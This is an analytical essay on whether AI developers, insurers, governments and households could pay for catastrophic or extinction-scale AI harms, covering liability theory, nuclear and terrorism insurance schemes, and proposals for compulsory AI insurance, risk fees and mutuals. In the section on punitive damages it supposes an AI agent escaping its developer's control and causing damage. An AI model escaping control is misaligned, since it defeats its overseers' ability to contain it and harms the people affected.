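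Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the reduction convincing. Posner noted that studies of people's choices don't cover such tiny risks, but this isn't evidence that people value their lives less when facing them. People do ignore many remote dangers, but they tend to overestimate those they dread or don't understand. Posner also argued that willingness to pay changes in a complicated way when risks are large, and might do the same when they are very small. But in standard models, the value of a life becomes constant once the risk falls below about 1 in 1,000.

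Parson estimates that using a conventional value per life would make Posner's $600 trillion figure for extinction 40 to 100 times larger, or $24–60 quadrillion. That is within the range of $8.2–82 quadrillion for today's population, so the $600 trillion is best treated as a very low estimate.

### The gap for each payer

The next table compares these harms with the money each group of payers could draw on. Reinsurers have $0.8 trillion of capital, and seven of the largest AI companies have $1.9 trillion of equity. Governments could borrow about $11 trillion on a cautious estimate and $44 trillion on a generous one, and households own $570 trillion. Each cell shows log₁₀(H/C), the gap in orders of magnitude. Bold marks harms the group's money would cover, at least on paper. Dollar figures in the table are in trillions.

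| Harm | Reinsurers (0.8) | AI companies (1.9) | Governments, cautious (11) | Governments, generous (44) | Households (570) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on payments (3.5) | 0.6 | 0.3 | **−0.5** | **−1.1** | **−2.2** |
| COVID-19, world output (13.8) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **−0.5** | **−1.6** |
| COVID-19, full US cost (16) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | **−0.4** | **−1.6** |
| War, most extreme Lloyd's case (50) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | **−1.1** |
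| Pandemic killing 1%, $1 million a life (82) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **−0.8** |
| Extinction, Posner (600) | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Bioterrorism in the US, Posner (1,000) | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Nuclear war killing 5 billion, $1 million a life (5,000) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Extinction, $1 million a life (8,200) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Extinction, $10 million a life (82,000) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

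Reinsurers and AI companies could not cover any of the harms in the table. The largest loss insurers have ever paid for a single event, $108 billion for Hurricane Katrina, is less than a hundredth of the output lost to COVID-19. Governments could cover a cyberattack and, on the generous estimate, a pandemic like COVID-19. Only households have enough wealth to cover a worse pandemic or a very costly war, but most of it is in homes and shares that they could not all sell at once.

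If each life is valued at $1 million, the loss from human extinction exceeds reinsurance capital by 4.0 orders of magnitude, so that capital would cover a hundredth of a cent per dollar of harm. All household wealth would cover about 7 cents per dollar, a gap of 1.2 orders of magnitude. At $10 million a life, the gaps are 5.0 and 2.2 orders of magnitude.

The older harm figures are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting Posner's $600 trillion from 2004 to today's prices would raise it to about $1 quadrillion and add 0.2 to every gap in that row.

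### What a tenfold error would change

A tenfold error moves the gap by 1, so a gap above 2 would stay positive even if the harm estimate were ten times too high and the capacity estimate ten times too low. For extinction, the gap is above 2 for reinsurers, AI companies and governments even at $1 million a life, so concluding that these payers could not cover it does not require a precise value of life.

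The comparison with household wealth is less secure. At $1 million a life, the gap of 1.2 survives one tenfold error but not two. It closes completely if the value of a life is

$570 trillion ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ $70,000,

which is simply the average wealth per person. Posner's $50,000 is below that level, and the $600 trillion exceeds household wealth only because Posner doubled the number of deaths. But $70,000 is lower than the average even for low-income countries, so a realistic world figure is probably well above it. A broader definition of wealth doesn't close the gap either. The World Bank's total of about $1,550 trillion, which includes future earnings, still leaves a gap of 0.7.

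The estimates of what governments could pay and what COVID-19 cost are too close to support a firm conclusion. The IMF's figure for lost output halved in 18 months, which changes the gap by 0.3 orders of magnitude, enough to determine whether the cautious estimate of government borrowing covers the harm. The gaps for reinsurers are probably too small. Reinsurers could realistically spend only $125–500 billion of their $800 billion on one event, which widens every gap in their column by 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude.

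### When the catastrophe damages the payers

All the gaps in the main table are calculated as if the event left the payers unharmed. If world GDP fell by 28 percent, existing public debt would equal 132 percent of GDP, the record level that the generous estimate uses as its limit, and governments could borrow nothing more. Households would lose some of their wealth, and the victims would own part of what remained.

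The next table applies these two corrections. The percentages are illustrative guesses. For the attack on the United States, all Americans count as victims, and they own about a third of the world's household wealth.

| Harm | Fall in world GDP | Gap for governments, before and after | Victims' share of wealth | Fall in others' wealth | Gap for households, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
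| War, most extreme Lloyd's case | 10% | 0.1 → 0.2 | 10% | 20% | −1.1 → −0.9 |
| Bioterrorism in the US, Posner | 20% | 1.4 → 1.9 | 33% | 30% | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| Nuclear war killing 5 billion | 70% | 2.1 → no capacity | 80% | 70% | 0.9 → 2.2 |
| Extinction | 100% | no capacity | 100% | none left | no capacity |

The correction is small for the war and very large for the nuclear war, where only $34 trillion of household wealth would remain to transfer. Extinction would leave nobody to pay, so the capacity is zero and the gap has no finite value. After other catastrophes, survivors can use money to help repair the damage. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) describes extinction as different in structure as well as scale, because the economy can recover after a war or a recession.

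A smaller harm can also grow if it damages the payers. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. They point to the months after September 11, when the loss of terrorism insurance held up construction and grounded aircraft. Reinsurers' capital could cover the $100 billion of direct damage, though probably not without disrupting their other business. If the eventual harm were $3 trillion, the gap for reinsurers would rise from −0.9 to 0.6.

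### Does a quadrillion-dollar harm mean anything?

Some critics find these numbers absurd. The Mises Institute, a libertarian research group, called Posner's $600 trillion an "unintentional reductio ad absurdum" of the economic analysis of law. A more precise objection is that the value of a statistical life doesn't apply to extinction, which is certain death for everyone. *The value of a statistical life* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2019) defines this value as the "local tradeoff rate" between money and the risk of death, meaning the rate for small changes in risk.

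If someone who earns $60,000 a year would pay $60 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $6 million. At the same rate, avoiding a 1-in-1,000 risk would cost $6,000, which the person could pay. Avoiding a 1-in-10 risk would cost $600,000, or ten years' income, and avoiding certain death would cost $6 million, which the person will never have. Added up for the whole world, such sums come to more than humanity could pay, even to save itself.

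Economic models that stay within this limit still give very large numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates what share of its consumption a society would give up to avoid extinction caused by AI. The society would give up 87.5 percent every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and 92 percent to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. These results assume that extra consumption loses value fairly quickly as people get richer, so people would give up most of it to stay alive.

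The world consumes about $87 trillion a year, and 87.5 percent of that is $76 trillion. Valuing the same 10 percent risk at $1 million a life gives 0.1 × $8.2 quadrillion = $820 trillion, or about 11 years of payments of that size. At $10 million a life, it would take 108 years. The objection has some force against the higher value, but the lower one is not out of proportion to what people might sacrifice.

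What people can pay is also a poor measure of how much they stand to lose. Someone with $1,000 in savings can pay at most $1,000 to keep a leg, but no court would set the damages for losing it at $1,000. Damages are supposed to make up for the loss, and as a risk grows, the sum people would demand to accept it rises much faster than the sum they could pay to avoid it. In *The End of the World As We Know It?*, Hemel recounts Posner's example of Russian roulette. Most people might want billions of dollars to accept its one-in-six chance of death, and most would refuse any sum for certain death. If the harm is measured by what people would demand to accept it, $82 quadrillion is too low.

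The extinction figure is most useful when the chance of extinction is small, because each person then faces only a small risk, which is what the value of a statistical life was designed for. If an activity has a probability p of killing everyone, its expected harm is p × H. A gap of 4.0 against reinsurance capital therefore also means that the expected harm from a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction is about equal to all that capital.

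Jones applies this reasoning to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. That is more than a year's GDP per person, but it is reasonable for someone with 40 years left to live. In Jones's main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk each year for a decade. The result depends on how well the spending works, and the best amount is zero in some cases where the risk is low and the spending is ineffective.

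For a catastrophe that leaves survivors, the gap still shows roughly how much of the harm would go unpaid. For extinction, the gap is useful only for pricing the risk in advance, and that price may be affordable even when the harm is not. If each life is valued at $1 million, an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone would cause an expected $8.2 billion of harm a year. Anthropic held roughly $249 billion in cash after its November 2026 share sale, enough to pay that amount for about 30 years.

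## What the shortfall does to liability, insurance and bonds

A judgment-proof operator can't fully compensate the victims of an accident and has too little reason to prevent one. Compensating the victims of a $1 trillion accident takes $1 trillion, but the risk of losing a much smaller sum may be enough to make the operator more careful.

### How much care an operator takes

Shavell's model describes an operator with assets A that might cause an accident with harm H. The operator spends x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, p(x). The best level of care for everyone together minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm,

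x + p(x)H.

The operator pays at most A, so it minimizes

x + p(x) min(A, H).

If A is at least as large as H, the two expressions are the same and the operator takes the right amount of care. If A is smaller, the operator stops spending on care once another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages, even if that dollar would save the victims a hundred dollars.

For example, suppose the harm is $1 trillion and the yearly probability of an accident is 0.1 percent divided by x, with x in billions of dollars. Doubling the spending then halves the risk. The operator minimizes x + 0.001A/x, with A also in billions, which gives

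x = √(0.001A).

| Assets | H/A | Gap | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 | 0 | $1 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 10 | 1 | $316 million | 0.32% | $3.2 billion |
| $10 billion | 100 | 2 | $100 million | 1% | $10 billion |
| $1 billion | 1,000 | 3 | $32 million | 3.2% | $32 billion |

The operator cuts its spending on care by 68 percent when the gap is 1 and by 97 percent when the gap is 3. At a gap of 3, an accident becomes 32 times as likely.

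The operator may also run projects that nobody should run. With assets of $10 billion, it spends $100 million a year on care and expects to pay another $100 million in damages (1 percent of $10 billion). So any project that earns more than $200 million a year looks profitable to the operator, although its true cost is $10.1 billion a year. Even with the best possible care, the project would cost $2 billion a year.

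These numbers depend on how well spending on care reduces risk. Dari Mattiacci (2003) calls this the precaution technology and points out that the effect of limited assets varies greatly with it. Suppose instead that the risk is 10 percent a year without any care, and that each $100 million of spending halves it. The best amount to spend is then about $940 million. An operator with $100 billion in assets spends 65 percent of the best amount, one with $10 billion spends 30 percent, and one with $1 billion spends nothing, because its first $100 million would reduce its expected damages by only $50 million. Shavell proved in 1986 that an operator may take no care if its assets are low enough.

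Both examples assume strict liability, which makes the operator pay whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that this rule works better when operators are somewhat short of money, because taking the required care frees them from liability. If courts in the first example required $1 billion of care, an operator with $250 billion would barely find it worthwhile to comply, whereas under strict liability it would spend only $500 million.

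The negligence rule requires courts to know how much care is enough. Trout notes that in practice courts mostly compare a defendant with the rest of its industry. If all AI developers spend too little on safety, courts making this comparison would excuse them all.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Judgment-proof operators have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, so a law has to require it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insures against a liability of $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

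Compulsory insurance works by making the operator pay before the accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected payment is $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful its customer is, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the premium by $500, whereas the same effort would save only $100 without insurance.

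If the insurer can't see how careful a customer is, the premium stays the same whatever the customer does, and insurance makes the customer less careful. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer observes nothing and covers the whole loss, the customer takes no care.

A minimum level of assets avoids this problem, since the operator still loses its own money. But it excludes some operators who could pay for the harm they cause on average, so the best requirement is lower than the full harm. Shavell imagined a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage, with an expected loss of only about $100,000. A requirement of $2 million would keep out owners who are willing to pay $100,000 for the right to run the plant.

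A bond works much like an asset requirement. A bond set at the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) would be too small. The operator forfeits the bond only if the harm occurs, so the operator's expected loss would be far smaller than the expected harm.

Neither remedy can make up the shortfall for very large harms. Nobody seems able to buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and few operators could meet an asset requirement of $1 trillion. For nuclear accidents and terrorism, American law has added other payers.

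### The nuclear scheme

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants. The act limits what the owners must pay after an accident and guarantees that money up to that limit will be available. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover and a surcharge.

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
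|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | $15.0 billion, or $158 million per reactor |
| 5 percent surcharge | The same owners | about $0.8 billion |
| Total | | $16.3 billion |

Of the 95 reactors in the pool, 94 are operating and one, in California, is closed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The country still had 94 licensed reactors in August 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Energy*, 2026), so the total has probably changed little.

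After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. In return, the owners owe nothing above the cap. If losses exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

Victims might also wait a long time for the full sum, because a yearly limit on payments protects the owners' finances. Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, or $2.3 billion a year in total, so collecting everything would take almost seven years.

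No accident has used up the first layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs and living expenses for evacuated families.

The scheme has therefore worked well for small accidents, but no large accident has tested it. Fukushima did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The gap between that damage and $16.3 billion is 0.7. Because three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, the Congressional Research Service calculates a higher limit of $47.8 billion for a similar American accident, which would reduce the gap to 0.3.

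Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that it gives victims a reliable source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme for 40 years, to the end of 2065.

The shared layer gives an owner little extra reason to run its own plant safely, because the owner of a reactor that melts down pays the same $166 million, including the surcharge, as the owner of every other reactor. It also means that every owner can lose money through another owner's carelessness. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares good practice. Trout recounts that the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by showing the company's board and the government regulator warnings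 that the company had ignored.

### The terrorism backstop

Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks, so Congress created a government backstop in 2002. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, which businesses can decline, and the Treasury pays part of the losses after an attack (InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026)).

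Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the program covers. If the industry's losses exceed $200 million, the Treasury then pays 80 percent of the insurer's remaining losses. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in losses pays the first $200 million. The Treasury pays $640 million of the other $800 million, so the insurer pays $360 million in total. Neither the Treasury nor the insurers have to pay for losses above $100 billion in a year, a limit that is less than twice what September 11 cost insurers in today's prices.

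The program has never had to pay a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), from Congressman Mike Flood's office, but it still affects the insurance market. When Congress let it lapse briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect at once, and businesses lost their terrorism cover without notice, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office.

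The program will expire on December 31, 2027, unless Congress renews it. In June 2026, the House passed an extension to 2034. The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both extensions would last seven years but set different thresholds (Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). House leaders scheduled another renewal vote for the week of December 7, according to Newsroom America.

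The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, although it can recover some of its spending later through a surcharge on commercial policies. The backstop therefore helps insurers to sell cover but doesn't reward anyone for reducing the risk. That would matter much more for AI than it does for terrorism, because the AI developers who might buy the insurance can also make an accident less likely, whereas terrorists aren't the policyholders.

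The existing backstop would be of limited use after an AI catastrophe. The Treasury can pay only for events the government has certified as terrorism, so an accident would not qualify, however much damage it caused.

### Mandatory cover for AI developers

In 2024 Trout proposed a scheme for AI that borrows heavily from Price-Anderson. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. They alone would be liable, so victims could not sue the businesses that used their models. The developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability.

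Trout gives several reasons for the cap. Without one, insurers would charge prohibitive premiums. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so compulsory insurance with a cap well above the company's assets would still raise the sum at stake. Trout also expects that a cap far above about $200 billion would hardly make developers more careful and would mostly lead them to develop less AI.

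The last point is doubtful. In the first example, an operator liable for $200 billion would spend $447 million a year on care, less than half of the $1 billion that a $1 trillion harm justifies. In the second, it would spend about three-quarters of the best amount. Trout would be right if developers ran out of useful safety work to pay for, but many of the field's basic problems are unsolved.

The supply of insurance also limits the scheme. A $200 billion liability is ten times the most insurance anyone seems able to buy, and insurers are starting to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Even a pool of insurers, like the one for nuclear plants, could cover only a fraction of the cap.

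### The government as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government should insure developers against harms that no private insurer could cover, and charge them for it. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. The fee would depend on how likely the model was to cause various disasters and how bad those disasters would be.

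Nobody has the data to calculate these probabilities, so the government would survey experts, including the developers. Trout proposes to reward honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of them put a risk at 1 in 1,000 but the group predicted that only 20 percent would, everyone who gave that answer gets a bonus. People tend to give higher estimates of how common an opinion is when they hold it themselves, so an expert's honest answer is usually the one most likely to be more common than the group predicted.

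Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, and making sure most of the experts have no financial interest. The government would fine developers for colluding and reward people who reported them.

The fees would pay for safety research under a formula that favors projects with broad support. A project's total funding would be

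(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing.

A fee of this kind could lead a developer to take the right amount of care even if nobody could pay for the harm. In the first example, a fee equal to p(x) × $1 trillion would add the full expected harm to the operator's costs, so the operator would choose to spend $1 billion on care. The fee would then be $1 billion a year, a thousandth of the possible harm.

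This works only if the fee falls when the developer becomes safer. A fee based mainly on computing power would encourage smaller models without rewarding better safeguards. Trout makes the same criticism of the fees the government once charged nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output. Experts' estimates of the probability of harm are also likely to be very rough. If they range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the right fee for a $1 trillion harm could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion.

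The government's promise to pay is also worth less as the harm grows. Trout acknowledges in a footnote that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks. For such risks, the program would be more like a tax than insurance. In 2025 Trout described it as effectively a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to other people.

### Punitive damages for warning signs

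In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using the courts instead. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the developer would pay compensation plus punitive damages that reflect the risk of that catastrophe.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control for a day and does $50 million of damage. A jury decides that a failure like this has a 1-in-100,000 chance of turning into a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, so the developer pays that plus the $50 million, or $150 million in total. It can afford this, although it could never have paid $10 trillion.

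Trout raises four objections. American courts have never used punitive damages like this, and using them this way might violate the constitutional right to due process. It may be hard to find smaller harms that reliably point to uninsurable ones. Juries would estimate the connection between the two inconsistently and without much of the relevant information. Developers might also decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

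The objection about estimates is serious, because a jury that chose 1 in 10,000 in the example would raise the punitive damages to $1 billion. Trout's own fee depends on the same kind of guess, though it has the advantage that a panel of experts would make the guess every year, while a court would make it only after an accident. More fundamentally, Weil's proposal works only if a smaller accident comes before the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is the first serious failure, the developer will never have paid anything for the risk.

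### Sharing one developer's debt

Benjamin Gil Friedman's 2025 proposal, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the rest of the industry share any part of a loss that the responsible developer can't pay. It resembles the second layer of Price-Anderson but would have far fewer and far richer members.

Seven of the largest AI companies have combined equity of about $1.9 trillion. If a developer with $10 billion caused $1 trillion of harm and these seven companies shared the remaining $990 billion, they would lose more than half of their equity, but victims would in theory be compensated in full. Each company would also have a strong reason to monitor its rivals, because it would pay about a seventh of the bill for any rival's disaster, compared with the roughly one-hundredth that the owner of one nuclear reactor pays for an accident at another.

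The real total would probably be lower after an AI catastrophe, partly because these companies own parts of one another. AI developers may also find it harder than utilities do to monitor their rivals. They compete for customers in a way that nuclear plants don't, and a developer might have to reveal its most valuable secrets before a rival could judge how safe it was. A careful company could still go bankrupt because of a careless one it couldn't stop. Even without these problems, the pool would cover only a small part of the largest harms, with a gap of 3.6 for extinction at $1 million a life.

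### Are the richest developers judgment-proof?

Trout's 2024 papers treated judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, as the main reason developers might take too little care. Trout reconsidered this view in 2025. The largest developers could easily pay the $20 billion that insurers might cover, so requiring them to buy that cover would do little to change how much they stand to lose.

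Shavell's model supports this argument. The next table adds $20 billion of compulsory insurance to the first example, in which the harm is $1 trillion. It assumes that insurers can observe how much care an operator takes and adjust its premium to match. The operator with $249 billion has about as much as Anthropic holds in cash.

| Operator's assets | Yearly chance of an accident without insurance | With $20 billion of cover | Reduction in risk |
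|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.2% | 0.69% | 78% |
| $10 billion | 1.0% | 0.58% | 42% |
| $249 billion | 0.20% | 0.19% | 4% |

Insurance greatly reduces the risk from a small developer but hardly changes the risk from a rich one. Trout also thinks compulsory cover should reliably help with smaller companies.

But in the table, even the operator with $249 billion spends only half as much on care as a $1 trillion harm justifies, and the fraction is much smaller for larger harms. Trout's $20 billion test can't rule out a serious distortion for harms hundreds or thousands of times larger, but it shows that ordinary insurance would not correct such a distortion.

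Trout also objects that the model counts only the assets a company has now and ignores its future profits and anything else it would lose in bankruptcy. Market value therefore matters more here than it did for paying victims. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its owners could lose the $1.3 trillion that investors think the company is worth, even if victims could collect only a few hundred billion. On that measure, the owners have enough at stake to take a $1 trillion harm fully into account. But for extinction, valued at $1 million a life, the first example's formula still implies that they would spend just over 1 percent of the right amount.

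People who run companies may not respond to such sums in the way the model assumes. Trout suspects that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Competition may have a stronger effect, because a developer that falls behind could lose its investors within a year or two, while a catastrophe might never happen.

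Safety research has a similar problem, because the company that pays for it shares the benefits with its rivals. An accident at one developer would also damage the reputation of the others. Founders of new companies tend to be optimistic, and the developers that most underestimate the danger may grow the fastest. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This suggests developers do too little of it, but the survey can't show whether competition, optimism or limited liability is the cause.

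### A mutual insurer

These other problems led Trout to a different design for compulsory insurance. Only the few most advanced developers would have to buy it, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the insurer could not exclude attacks on infrastructure, biological harm or nuclear harm. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the risk and the decisions would stay inside the same company.

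The insurers Trout spoke to would probably charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. But Trout doesn't expect insurers to offer cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly, at a higher price.

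Trout prefers a mutual because its members have reason to reduce one another's losses. Members would get back any surplus, and their own engineers could help judge the risks. Utilities already own such an insurer for damage to their nuclear plants. Many of the best examples of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, though this may partly be because industries that already cooperate well are more likely to form them.

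The mutual would be a tiny source of compensation. A $1 trillion harm would be 500 times its $2 billion, a gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude, and developers such as Anthropic have far more than $2 billion. A single fault in a widely shared technique could also lead several members to claim at once, and only the members could refill the fund. The mutual would be useful mainly as an inspector with its own money at risk. Trout and colleagues also suggest a developers' mutual for the most extreme AI risks.

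### Would insurers make AI safer?

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that they would. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw on the record of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. Cyber insurers have had trouble telling which customers are secure, so premiums depend mostly on simple facts such as a company's size and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore save little on its premium. With AI, the technology changes faster and most of the experts work for the developers.

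If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, compulsory insurance would resemble Shavell's case in which the insurer can't observe how careful its customers are, and could make developers less careful. Insurers might also protect themselves in ways that don't help the public, such as adding exclusions until the policy covers very little, encouraging customers to complete checklists, or helping them avoid liability after an accident.

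Trout accepts that pricing would be difficult but says a government agency would have the same trouble. Insurers don't always need an accurate price, because they can refuse to cover a company until it adopts a specific safeguard. Cyber insurers, for example, have required customers to add a second login step after the password. A crude premium based on a developer's size could also discourage it from releasing powerful systems too quickly, even if it did nothing to improve each system's safeguards.

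Trout's evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums in claims that year. They had evidently charged enough for the risk as a whole. This shows that insurers can profit from covering an uncertain risk, but they can do so without making their customers any safer.

Nuclear insurance gives more support to Trout's side. The insurance pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. But plant owners also answer to a strict government regulator, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to the insurers. Nuclear plants also stay in one place for decades and change slowly. An AI insurer would need similar access to developers' systems and staff, and would have to repeat its inspections every few months.

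### What a small bond can do

A bond of $20 billion would pay the victims of a $1 trillion accident 2 cents on the dollar. Better incentives to be careful can't make up for the missing money. Shavell treats compensation as a separate problem, which victims can partly solve by insuring themselves and governments by setting up a public fund. But such a fund can compensate victims without giving companies a reason to be careful. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout thinks such a fund makes sense only with strict regulation.

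The same $20 billion can do much more to prevent the accident if it adds to what the operator stands to lose. The operator in the first example, which has $1 billion, might persuade investors to put up a $20 billion bond. If the investors can monitor the operator and charge it more when it takes risks, the bond has the same effect as the insurance in the last table and reduces the chance of an accident by 78 percent.

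If Anthropic moved $20 billion of its own cash into a bond, its owners would have no more at stake than before, because a large accident could already cost them that money. The bond would still help victims slightly, because lenders and suppliers could not claim the $20 billion first.

A bond can also enforce a safety rule, and then its size need not depend on the possible harm. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping a required test, and inspectors would have a one-in-four chance of catching it. If it would forfeit more than $200 million when caught, it would lose money on average by skipping the test, whether the test guards against $1 billion of harm or $1 quadrillion. The regulator still has to know which tests are worth requiring. Shavell points out that an operator that follows every rule pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity.

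A bond that a developer forfeits only after the harm cannot deter anyone from risking extinction. The developer's owners would lose their lives and their money with or without the bond, and nobody would be left to collect it. A penalty for skipping a test or a fee for each training run can still change what a developer does, because the government collects it while everyone is alive.
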